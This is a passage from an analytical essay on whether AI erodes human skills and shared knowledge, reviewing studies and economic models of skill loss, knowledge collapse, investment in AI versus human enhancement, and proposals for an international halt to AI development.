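| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying answers. In the second trial, they screened people with a test they took before the assistant was available. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that people did worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that they gave up more easily.

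In the second trial, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent.

These results don't show that ten minutes with a chatbot damages the mind. People who worked alone had practised on every earlier problem, while those who copied answers had hardly practised. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so some people may have lost interest when the help ended. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so they could not tell whether the effect would last even a few hours.

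### When an AI tutor helps

AI can also be part of successful teaching. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a trial in which more than 200 chess club students trained with an AI tutor for three months. The software chose when to give one group tips. The other group received the same tips but could also ask for help at any time, including to see the best move. Performance rose by 64 per cent in the first group and 30 per cent in the second, and the difference was still there weeks later.

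Students with on-demand help used it sparingly at first. By the end they were asking for the best move every three or four moves, even though they told the researchers they knew this would hurt their learning. Strong players overused it too. Because both groups had AI help, the trial does not show whether either group learned more than it would have by practising without AI.

The trial shows that a tutor's design matters, but its limits work only if students accept them. Someone whose tutor withholds an answer can usually get it from another chatbot. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about a quarter still did.

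### Does the effect last?

Skilled professionals may lose abilities they stop practising. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues on doctors who perform colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After the doctors got used to working with AI, their detection rate without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

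That is a drop of about a fifth among experienced doctors doing real work, which makes it more worrying than a lower quiz score. But the study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. The two detection rates also don't show how quickly the doctors would recover the skill if they went back to working without AI.

Some effects on learning last for weeks. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) cites a study in which students who had used ChatGPT to learn remembered significantly less 45 days later than those who had not. Most likely they had learned less to begin with, so this is not evidence that their ability to learn or reason declined.

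*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) treats irreversible decline caused by AI as a hypothesis because long-term evidence is scarce. It discusses a study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues in which 54 adults wrote essays in three 20-minute sessions over four months. People who wrote with a language model were worse at quoting their own essays immediately afterwards, and recordings of their brain activity during the task showed weaker connectivity. Both results are unsurprising if the model did much of the writing, and neither shows a permanent change in the brain. School results don't settle the question either, since PISA science scores fell for years before ChatGPT appeared and were stable between 2022 and 2025.

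*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that records of how people use AI at work mostly cover skilled workers, while controlled experiments mostly cover students and novices and follow them only briefly. A person can also be an expert in one field and a beginner in another, so job titles are a poor guide to who is still learning. To find out whether AI produces weaker experts, researchers would have to follow beginners for years. So far, there is good evidence that people learn less about a task when they let AI do it, some evidence that professionals lose particular skills, and no good evidence of a lasting decline in general reasoning ability.

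### How better advice could erode shared knowledge

Even if AI doesn't affect people's ability to learn, it can change whether learning is worth the effort. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* using two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone, while specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms, concerns a single case. Specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. For example, a doctor who doesn't understand the disease can't make sense of the patient's symptoms.

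The argument has five steps:

1. People who work on their own problem also add a little to general knowledge. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug, for example, may post the explanation online for others.
2. The engineer's main reward is a working system. Helping strangers brings almost no private benefit, so it has little influence on how hard the engineer works.
3. AI then offers accurate advice about the engineer's particular system. Investigating the problem in person brings less extra benefit, so the engineer does less of it.
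4. Individual decisions may improve at first. But people now add less to general knowledge, and what they already know goes out of date as the world changes.
5. With less general knowledge, understanding one's own case becomes less useful, which further weakens the reason to learn.

One equation tracks the stock of general knowledge from one period to the next:

1 / X_next = 1 / (X + λIe) + Σ²

Here X is the precision of general knowledge, e is each person's learning effort, I is the number of people who share what they learn, and λ is how much each unit of effort adds. The term Σ² represents change in the world, which makes old knowledge less accurate. More effort raises X, and faster change lowers it.

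Whether knowledge shrinks or disappears depends on how much people reduce their effort when the reward for it falls, which economists call the elasticity of effort. Knowledge can disappear only if this elasticity is above 4, meaning that a 1 per cent fall in the reward reduces effort by more than about 4 per cent.

The cut-off exists because, when knowledge (X) is already scarce, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2), where ε is the elasticity. If knowledge halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 6, people cut their effort to an eighth, so knowledge keeps shrinking. With an elasticity of 2, they only halve their effort, which is more than enough to maintain knowledge, so it recovers.

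If the elasticity is above 4, general knowledge falls to zero from any starting point once AI accuracy passes a threshold. Below that threshold, a society that starts with plenty of knowledge keeps most of it, while one that starts with too little still loses all of it. If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge but never eliminates it.

An elasticity above 4 would be a very strong response. Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate it for any occupation, and they accept that rules such as a minimum number of years of medical training make effort less responsive. Their model therefore gives more support to the claim that shared knowledge could decline than to the claim that it will collapse.

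Some evidence supports the first part of the mechanism. Cai (2026), in *The AI Skill Trap*, cites a 25 per cent fall after ChatGPT's release in weekly contributions to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Some of the missing posts may have been repeats of old questions, so the loss of knowledge could be much smaller than the fall in posts.

### A limit on accuracy, and objections to the model

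In the model, people benefit from moderately accurate personal advice, but very accurate advice makes them worse off in the long run. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore propose that a regulator add random noise to AI recommendations, in two stages. The regulator would first suppress personalised advice completely, so that people had to learn for themselves. Once general knowledge had recovered, it would allow advice up to the accuracy that maximises long-run welfare. A society with enough general knowledge could skip the first stage, and AI that was already less accurate than the limit would not be affected.

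Such a limit would be hard to set. When very many people share what they learn, the ratio of the best accuracy to the collapse threshold approaches ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the elasticity. If ε is above 4, the regulator would be aiming for more than 80 per cent of the accuracy that causes collapse, without knowing exactly where the threshold was. It would also be giving today's patients worse advice so that future doctors would know more.

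The proposal applies only to advice about particular cases. Tools that help people pool general knowledge always raise welfare in the model, because they make each person's effort useful to more people.

One objection is that the people in the model are all alike, make decisions for a single period, and produce general knowledge only as a by-product. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that real societies also contain experienced people who preserve and pass on knowledge for its own sake, or for the sake of those who depend on them. He or she compares them to grandmothers, who use decades of experience to help younger relatives survive. Personalised AI advice does little to weaken these people's motives. Even a few of them would keep adding to general knowledge, so it could never fall to zero.

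Robbins is right about the mathematics, but the objection rules out only total collapse, not a long decline. Acemoglu and colleagues reach the same mathematical result when they add a steady supply of AI-generated knowledge, but in that version more accurate personal advice still reduces general knowledge. Experienced people also start out as learners, and the senior doctors of 2050 are learning medicine now.

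AI's own discoveries raise a bigger problem for the model. In its basic version, only people produce general knowledge, but AI systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in autumn 2026. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can create new knowledge where a program can check the answer, as in games and formal proofs. Cai argues that most professional work is different, because the results of a medical or legal judgment come late and are hard to score, so AI still needs to learn from skilled people. Where AI doesn't need to learn from people, knowledge may keep growing after they stop contributing, but that growth would no longer show that people were keeping pace.

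### Why a manager may accept skill loss

Employers often decide how much their workers use AI. Caosun and Aral represent a worker's output as:

y = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

- y is the worker's output.
- u is how intensively the worker uses AI, from 0 (never) to 1 (for everything).
- S is the worker's unaided skill, measured by how much they would produce without AI.
- (1 − u)S is the part of the output that the worker produces alone.
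- α is the benefit AI brings regardless of who uses it.
- β is how much the benefit of AI depends on the user's skill.
- γ is how quickly the benefit shrinks as AI takes on tasks that suit it less.

Skill gradually moves towards S̄(1 − u), where S̄ is the worker's full potential and u is the share of the time they use AI. Someone who uses AI half the time ends up with half their potential skill.

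Take a worker who starts at full potential, with S and S̄ both equal to 1, and set α, β and γ to 1 as well. Skill adjusts at a rate κ of 0.3 a year. The manager discounts future output at a rate δ of 0.1 a year, so output a year from now counts for about 10 per cent less than output today. When β is 1, the most valuable level of AI use is:

u = (α − κS̄/(δ + κ)) / 2γ = (1 − 0.3/0.4) / 2 = 0.125

At first, output rises by 11 per cent:

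y = 0.875 × 1 + (1 + 1 − 0.125) × 0.125 ≈ 1.11

Over the following years the worker's skill falls towards 0.875, and output falls with it:

y = 0.875 × 0.875 + (1 + 0.875 − 0.125) × 0.125 ≈ 0.98

After about seven years, the worker produces less than they would have without AI, and their output stays lower for as long as the policy continues. But because the gains come before the losses, the discounted value of all the output is 10.16, compared with 10 without AI. A manager who foresees this still chooses AI.

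Warning the manager about skill loss would therefore change nothing, but a more patient manager would choose differently. At a discount rate of only 2 per cent a year, the best level of AI use would be about 0.03, and long-run output would be only 0.1 per cent lower than without AI.

Caosun and Aral reserve the term "augmentation trap" for cases where AI leaves workers worse off over their whole careers. This cannot happen if workers choose their own AI use with their long-term interests in mind. It can happen if the choice belongs to a manager who expects to move on after three years, which Caosun and Aral represent with a discount rate of 33 per cent. Applying that rate to the same worker gives:

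| | No AI | Chosen at a 10% discount rate | Chosen at a 33% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use (u) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.26 |
| Output at first | 1 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Skill in the long run | 1 | 0.875 | 0.74 |
| Output in the long run | 1 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Career value to a worker who discounts at 10% | 10 | 10.16 | 9.97 |

The impatient manager gets the largest immediate gain but leaves the worker slightly worse off than without AI. Workers who also value their skill for other reasons, such as being able to change jobs, lose more.

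Beginners can do much worse. When β is below 1, AI helps less skilled workers most, so they use it most, learn less and come to depend on it more. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, workers who start below a third of their potential eventually lose all their skill, while those who start above it reach their full potential.

Cai finds a similar split in a model fitted to data on wages and job turnover. The split persists even if moderate AI use speeds up learning, provided that handing all work to AI slows it down. Cai also considers a planner who chooses everyone's AI use to maximise total welfare. If all new workers started with little skill, the planner would cut average use from 0.88 to 0.39, and long-run lifetime welfare would rise by 11.8 per cent. The gain falls to about 0.3 per cent once Cai includes the output lost while people rebuild their skills.

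Caosun and Aral assume that using AI reduces skill. They acknowledge that this assumption leaves out AI that teaches, as well as new skills such as judging AI output. Firms can design work to preserve skill, for example by having junior lawyers write their own analysis before they see the AI version, but this usually reduces output in the short term.

The model also holds AI's abilities fixed. In the numerical case, if α rose from 1 to 2.75, the manager would do best to hand all the work to AI. The worker's skill would fall to zero, and output would settle at 1.75 instead of 1. Better AI would eliminate the loss of output, but the employer would no longer have a reason to preserve the worker's skill.

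### What could still reward learning

A firm may involve workers in tasks its AI does better, to keep them skilled enough to take over if the AI fails. In Singh and colleagues' two-period model, this lowers current output because the AI outperforms the worker whenever it functions. If workers cannot easily change jobs, the firm involves its least skilled workers the most, because they have the most to learn and are the cheapest to bring up to a useful standard.

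The pattern can reverse if workers can move between firms and firms pay about the same. Firms then compete for workers partly by offering jobs that build valuable skills. These jobs attract people whose skill is already close to the AI system's level, so firms may invest more in them and less in beginners. But if workers give little thought to what a job will teach them, firms invest less in skill than they would without competition, because trained workers can leave.

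As AI becomes more reliable, firms have less reason to keep people in practice to take over when it fails. For illustration, suppose a practised engineer would save a firm $1 million each time its AI system failed. Keeping that engineer ready is worth $100,000 a year if the system fails once every ten years, but only $10,000 a year if it fails once every hundred. The engineer also needs only enough skill to take over, which doesn't require improving as fast as the AI system does.

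AI can push some people to learn more, but it can also discourage valuable long-term work. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models a junior researcher choosing between a quick project and a slower, more valuable one. AI makes an unskilled researcher more likely to succeed but teaches them nothing. Resisting a quick reward takes effort, and the effort needed rises steeply with the size of the reward. AI can therefore discourage long-term work even among researchers who never use it, because they have a bigger temptation to resist.

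AI can also lead some researchers to acquire a skill they would otherwise avoid. Skilled researchers succeed at quick projects more often, which makes those projects tempting. Without AI, some researchers may stay unskilled to avoid that temptation. AI makes quick projects tempting for the unskilled as well, so staying unskilled loses its advantage and some decide to acquire the skill. This applies only if the slow project is worth much more than the quick one. For a researcher who succeeds half the time without AI, it must be worth more than three times as much. The result is logically sound, but it depends on an unusual motive, so the chess trial is better evidence that AI can support learning.

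High pay gives people another reason to learn. Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans*, assumes that each additional point of skill raises earnings by the same percentage, so it brings the most money to those who already earn most. Using IQ as a stand-in for skill and American household incomes, Kuhle estimates what one extra point added to annual earnings, in 2024 dollars:

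| IQ | 1975 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2,583 | $6,955 |
| 115 | $4,541 | $16,576 |
| 130 | $7,981 | $39,507 |

These amounts greatly overstate the value of IQ itself, because the calculation attributes all differences in household income to IQ. The increase over time is more informative, since it reflects how much more income has gone to the top. Kuhle argues that people may even invest too much in education. Some high pay comes from beating rivals to a dominant position in a market, and if everyone studies harder to do that, the extra effort partly cancels out.

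Kuhle's model doesn't include machines that can replace skilled people. If an AI system did the same work for less, extra skill would stop earning extra pay, no matter how much it earned in 2024. Kuhle also applies the model to AI companies, which have a similar reason to spend as much as they can on making their systems slightly better than their rivals'.

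## Does money flow to improving people or to improving machines?

Investors help decide which technologies get developed, while workers and managers choose among those that already exist. An investor with $100 million could back a company that makes AI systems or one that makes implants or embryo tests, and either might add to the world's total thinking. But under ordinary economic incentives, investors care about how much of the value comes back to them as profit. That depends on who owns the result, how soon it pays, whether the company can copy it, how governments regulate it and who suffers if it fails.

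### What an investor gets from a machine and from a mind

An AI company owns its model and can charge for every use of it, but a firm that trains a worker doesn't own the worker's mind. If a firm spends $50,000 to make an engineer better at reasoning, the engineer can take that improvement to a rival, which spent nothing on the training and can afford a higher salary. Firms therefore prefer to teach skills that are useful only to themselves, and leave general ability to workers, parents and the state. A company that sells enhancements is paid for its product but gets no share of what the customer later earns or discovers.

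People also take longer to pay off. An investor who could earn 10 per cent a year elsewhere needs a project that pays once, after t years, to return 1.1^t times its cost:

- after 3 years: 1.1^3 ≈ 1.3 times
- after 22 years: 1.1^22 ≈ 8.1 times

An AI product could plausibly take three years to arrive, while a newborn takes about 22 years to grow up and finish a degree.

The seller of an embryo test is paid immediately, but the parents must wait decades for the full return. Suppose a $5,999 test, the price Nucleus charged in 2025, raises a child's earnings by $3,000 a year over a 40-year career. (The $3,000 is hypothetical, and the calculation excludes the cost of IVF.) Discounted at 10 per cent, those extra earnings are worth about $3,600 today, less than the price of the test. At 3 per cent, they are worth about $36,000. Parents and governments, who often accept low returns, may therefore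 pay for improvements that a commercial investor would not fund.

Fast progress in AI makes long projects even less attractive. If machines have a 5 per cent chance each year of making the extra skill worthless, a successful 22-year project has to return about 25 times its cost, because it must also make up for the projects that fail. For a three-year project, the required return rises only from 1.3 to about 1.6 times its cost.

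Investors will wait for profits if they own a share of them. In May, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. That was about 20 times its annualized revenue at the time, so most of the profit investors were paying for must lie years ahead.

The low cost of copying AI strengthens the incentive to invest in machines rather than people. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) describes AI as a form of capital that costs a lot to develop and little to replicate. If a model costs $1 billion to develop, that is $1,000 per customer with a million customers and $10 with a hundred million. An implant needs a surgeon for every patient. Drugs and polygenic scores are closer to software. For example, a company can apply one score to any number of embryos. But low copying costs don't guarantee AI developers a profit. The price of a given level of AI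 performance has been falling at least fivefold a year, so a developer has to recover its costs before rivals catch up.

An American company can release a new AI model without a licence but must run clinical trials before it can sell a brain implant. Neuralink, founded in 2016, waited ten years for permission to begin its pivotal trial. If trials add five years, an investor who needs a return of 10 per cent a year must get back 1.6 times as much at the end.

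Regulation also pushes companies towards treating disease. Science Corporation makes an implant that restores some vision to people with macular degeneration. Technopolis News' *Science Corporation valued at $3.5B after $400M round* (2026) reports that the company wants to bring the implant to the United States through an exemption for devices that treat rare conditions. An implant for healthy people would treat no disease, so regulators would have less benefit to weigh against the risks of surgery.

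Risk discourages investment in AI less than it discourages investment in improving people. Shareholders can spread the risk of a failed AI project over many companies, and if AI harms people outside the company that makes it, the company often pays for only part of the damage. A failed enhancement may leave a patient with brain damage or a child with a lifelong illness, and the company may face lawsuits. Students also bear risk that they cannot spread as shareholders do, since someone who spends ten years learning a skill cannot get those years back if a machine can then do the same work.

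### Where the money goes

The largest investments in AI are in data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), nearly three times as much as two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). This total covers all capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses, but AI accounts for most of the growth.

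AI companies also raise money directly. OpenAI reported a $122 billion round in March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In November, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) describes the sale as the largest stock-market debut on record. *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that AI start-ups received 64 per cent of the world's venture funding in the third quarter.

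Brain implants attract far less money. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) records $4.32 billion for 31 companies since 2011, including money that investors have promised but not yet paid. The index is incomplete. Funding is clearly growing, and Alexander estimates in *Investors bet on transformative BCI tech for neuro disorders* that investors put in about $2 billion over two years. Reproductive genetics attracts even less. Its start-ups have typically announced rounds in the tens of millions of dollars. Preventive, which works on embryo editing, announced roughly $30 million in 2025.

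| Use of the money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion | 2026 |
| AI start-ups, venture funding | $102 billion | July to September 2026 |
| OpenAI, funding round | $122 billion | Reported March 2026 |
| Anthropic, private round and share sale | $146 billion | May and November 2026 |
| Brain implants, 31 companies | $4.3 billion | 2011 to 2026 |
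| Education worldwide | More than $5 trillion | Each year |

Between July and September 2026, the four technology companies spent more than $210 billion, or about $2.3 billion a day. At that rate, they spend as much in two days as the 31 implant companies have raised in 15 years. Even if the index omits nine-tenths of implant funding, the true total would equal less than three weeks of the four companies' spending.

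The amounts for AI overlap, because AI companies use much of the money they raise to rent computers in data centres that others have built. Some of this money also benefits people, because a better model improves assisted ability as long as people still add something to its work.

Spending on AI could fall if profits disappoint. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, dropped almost 13 per cent in a day in October. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after its investments, went from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, granted that spreading the investment over 25 years might be more convenient, but said "that's not the world that we live in" (quoted in Fitzgerald). If investors lost patience with AI, they would not necessarily fund implants instead, because implants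 would still be slow to earn a return and hard to copy.

### Why education spending adds so little growth

By UNESCO and World Bank estimates, governments and families spend more than $5 trillion a year on education, about seven times the four companies' capital spending. Yet people are not improving faster than machines, so money alone does not determine growth.

Most education spending replaces the skills of people who retire. If careers last 40 years, roughly one worker in forty leaves each year, and schools have to teach each replacement to read, calculate and do a job from scratch. A country could therefore spend heavily on education for a generation without making its workforce any more able.

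Data centres need replacing too, and much sooner. Google expects its servers to last about six years. But computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, so after six years the same money buys about 11 times as much computing power (1.5^6 ≈ 11.4). By contrast, a school that spends the same per pupil as six years ago produces roughly the same kind of school-leaver.

Education replaces lost skills, and it also raises average ability where children are still gaining access to school. Universities train the researchers who extend human knowledge. But most education spending brings people up to a level that others have already reached.

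### Research follows expected profit

Economists call the tendency of research to follow profit *directed technical change*. In a 2002 paper with that title, Daron Acemoglu described two forces that pull in opposite directions. Inventions that help a scarce resource are valuable because what it produces is expensive. Inventions that help an abundant resource have a bigger market. For machines (M) and people (L), with existing technology held fixed, the balance is:

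profit from improving machines / profit from improving people ∝ (M/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily machines can replace people. Suppose the number of machines per person rises tenfold. If σ is 2, machines replace people easily, and improving machines becomes about 3.2 times as profitable relative to improving people. If σ is 0.5, machines and people are complements, so people become the bottleneck and the relative profitability of improving machines falls to a tenth of its earlier level.

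Under this model, therefore, money need not always go to machines. Abundant, cheap AI should make more capable people more valuable for work that AI cannot do without people. But the formula leaves out the ownership problem, which is that an investor might struggle to profit from improving people even if they were the bottleneck.

The potential market is also larger for AI than for cognitive enhancement. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites an estimate by the start-up Mechanize that the world's wages total about $60 trillion a year. An AI system that could do a twentieth of that work would compete for about $3 trillion a year. Alexander reports that the market for brain-computer interfaces could reach $400 billion in the United States alone. Investors mostly expect that market to come from treating neurological disorders, not from making healthy people think better.

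### The Turing trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that businesses have too much incentive to build machines that imitate people. The title refers to Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its answers from a person's. Machines that do just what workers do can replace them, while machines that do something new can make workers more valuable. Brynjolfsson imagines that the ancient Greeks had automated all the work of their time, such as herding sheep and making pots. They would have had far more leisure but no antibiotics or aeroplanes, because most later progress came from doing things that nobody could do before.

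A firm might still choose to replace a worker even when making the worker more productive would create the same net gain. Suppose a worker earns $60,000 a year and two AI systems each cost $10,000 a year. One does the worker's whole job, so the firm saves $50,000. The other raises the value of the worker's output by $60,000, which is also a net gain of $50,000. But a more productive worker can ask for more pay, and if the worker gets half of that net gain, the firm keeps only $25,000, so it prefers the replacement.

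Replacing people is also easier to plan. An existing job has a known wage and a list of duties, so a developer can estimate the savings. A tool that extends what people can do may require a new way of working, and its market is harder to predict. Brynjolfsson calls the focus on replacing people a trap because workers who lose their economic value also lose the bargaining power they would need to change that.

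Hiring data offer some support. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to compare jobs more and less exposed to AI. After generative AI came into wide use, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs fell by 13 per cent relative to other jobs. Older workers in the same jobs had no similar decline. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people used AI mainly to automate tasks rather than to help them work. Pay changed much less than employment.

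Higher interest rates and cuts after the pandemic hiring boom could explain part of the decline, although the researchers tried to control for anything that affected a whole firm equally. The data also predate the much stronger models of 2026. Still, the pattern is worrying for human ability because people acquire much of their expertise in beginners' jobs. A firm that stops hiring beginners saves money now and can hope to recruit experienced staff trained by other firms.

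Drago and Laine had predicted that companies would first hire fewer beginners, which cuts costs without the trouble of firing anyone, and that AI would then replace increasingly senior staff as it improved. They call this "pyramid replacement". The payroll study is consistent with the first stage only. They describe the final stage, in which some firms have no human employees, as their most speculative.

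### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine extend the argument from companies to governments. They think powerful institutions invest in people because people bring in money, through taxes and profits, and because people can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. A government that depends on taxing its citizens gains when they become more productive, so it has a reason to build schools. If AI did nearly all the work, taxes on AI companies would replace taxes on wages, and educating citizens would no longer raise revenue. They call this loss of any incentive to invest in people the "intelligence curse."

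The name comes from the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth more than $24 trillion, yet nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect. Oil states still need some workers, and their oil will run out, whereas AI could replace workers, soldiers and officials and would keep improving.

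They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average OECD member's revenue in 2022. Oil provides about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. A sharp rise in the share from AI companies would be a sign that the curse was taking hold.

Drago and Laine's own examples also show that the resource curse is avoidable. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned about the same from natural resources per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades. Oman expanded its public services and cut child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Norway has saved more than $300,000 of oil wealth for each citizen. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries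 became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already strongly democratic did not.

Rich democracies would therefore start in a better position than most oil states. But Norway still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, so it has kept a financial reason to educate its people. A government could also share the income from AI generously without having a financial reason to educate its citizens. They might be healthy and well off while their thinking ability did not improve.

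The full intelligence curse argument applies only once machines can do nearly all valuable work. Most governments still gain when their citizens earn more. The argument therefore better explains why investment in people might fall after AI has overtaken them than why people are falling behind today.

### What could still draw money to people

Human skill can gain value as machines improve. Pena (2025) argues in *The Human Edge* that curiosity, critical thinking and self-control complement AI, and draws on the economist Michael Kremer's *O-ring theory*, in which one badly done task can ruin the whole product. Suppose a project fails if any of its ten steps goes wrong. AI does nine steps, and a person does the tenth. If each AI step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, raising the person's success rate from 80 to 90 per cent raises the project's chance of success by about 4 percentage points (0.1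 × 0.9^9). If each AI step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the same improvement adds about 9 points.

In this example, better AI more than doubles the value of a better person. That is an incentive to invest in people, but it disappears if AI learns to do the tenth step just as well. Pena's evidence that human talent still matters includes the large pay packages that Meta has offered AI specialists. These packages reward rare ability, but they draw able people into improving machines.

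Workers also have a reason to learn to use AI well. Zeytoon-Nejad argues that in many occupations their main competitors may be other workers who use AI, not AI itself. Such competition encourages them to improve their assisted ability more than their unaided ability.

Parents and workers will pay for an advantage over other people even if machines are far ahead of everyone. Chess players still hire coaches, although no coach could help them beat a computer. Most people in the survey Dolan describes would screen embryos for non-medical traits, so demand for genetic enhancement could grow without any prospect of matching AI. But buyers who only want to beat other people need just a small lead, so their demand could support a profitable industry that raises ability by a few points per generation.

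Governments and health insurers pay for treatments even when patients can't afford them. That gives companies a market for implants that restore speech or sight. The hospital operator Tenet Healthcare invested in Science Corporation's latest round, according to Technopolis News. But an implant that restores normal speech can succeed medically and commercially without exceeding normal ability.

Armed forces have a more direct interest in exceeding normal human ability. In 2018 DARPA, the American military's research agency, announced a programme to develop brain interfaces that able-bodied soldiers could use without surgery. A military advantage can justify research that would never make a profit. But a defence ministry that wants faster analysis or decisions can also buy AI systems and deploy thousands of copies without fitting anyone with a device.

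## Could different incentives change the outcome?

Governments could change these incentives by banning some AI development, paying for enhancement or taxing firms that replace workers. On the earlier estimates, AI research effort doubles every 2.6 months and human research effort every 17.7 years. To make the two grow equally fast, a government would have to slow the growth of AI effort about 82-fold, speed up the growth of human effort by the same factor, or do each about ninefold.

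### Halting AI to give people time

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares support making people smarter, but not so that they can race AI. They hope that enhanced researchers could solve the *alignment problem*, which is how to build a superintelligence whose goals are good for people. They think today's researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from a false one, much as alchemists could not tell whether they were close to making gold. People "one or two steps" beyond Einstein might notice when they were fooling themselves, and they would share other people's basic motives, which an AI system might not.

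This plan cannot work while AI development continues, because the enhanced researchers might need decades to do the work. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to shut down the leading AI companies first. A halt would cut AI's growth rate to nearly zero, so even slow human progress would be faster. But the halt would have to be long, since a child from an embryo selected today could not start research for about 23 years. People would also still trail AI at whatever it can already do.

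Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Yudkowsky and Soares. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. People could still use existing AI systems.

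A limit on computing would not be enough. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues use, then after about four years a training run at the limit would match one that needs 100 times as much computing today. The treaty therefore also restricts research, which is harder to detect than a data centre. Inspectors would have to rely on methods such as interviews and whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how such inspections might work, but leaves open which research to ban.

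Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### The penalty for slowing down first

A company that pauses for six months while its rivals' effective compute grows tenfold a year falls behind by a factor of about three. Countries face the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pact between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up, so either pause would be far shorter than 23 years.

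Firms can be trapped in this way even when they all see the harm coming. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model firms that replace workers who are also the industry's customers. Suppose ten firms each employ people at $60,000 a year, and AI can do a job for $18,000. With the spending habits that the paper uses as an illustration, each lost job costs the industry $21,000 in sales:

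- The firm that automates the job saves $42,000 in wages and loses a tenth of the sales, or $2,100. Its gain is $39,900.
- The other nine firms lose $18,900 between them, so the industry as a whole gains only $21,000.

Each additional job is harder to automate, and a firm stops when the cost of automating one more equals its own gain from doing so. In this example, firms automate almost twice as many jobs as would maximise their joint profits. Firms would not keep to a voluntary agreement to limit automation, because each does better by breaking it whatever the others do.

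Governments may not face quite the same choice. A government that expects superintelligence to bring it military dominance has a strong reason to build it first. One that expects superintelligence to kill everyone gains nothing by building it first, and mainly needs assurance that others have stopped. Inspections can provide that assurance, but they can't make a government fear superintelligence, so the prospects for a halt depend heavily on how many governments come to share Yudkowsky and Soares's fear.

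### Would smarter people also build AI faster?

Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, has set out the arguments for and against it. *HIA and X-risk part 1*, which Benson-Tilsen published as tsvibt (2025), makes the case in favour, beginning with a "reversal test". Making people less intelligent would probably not reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were the safest, so more intelligence should help. Good outcomes also tend to require more understanding than bad ones, as surgery takes more knowledge than injuring someone with a knife. And if millions of exceptionally able people were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to gamble on AGI.

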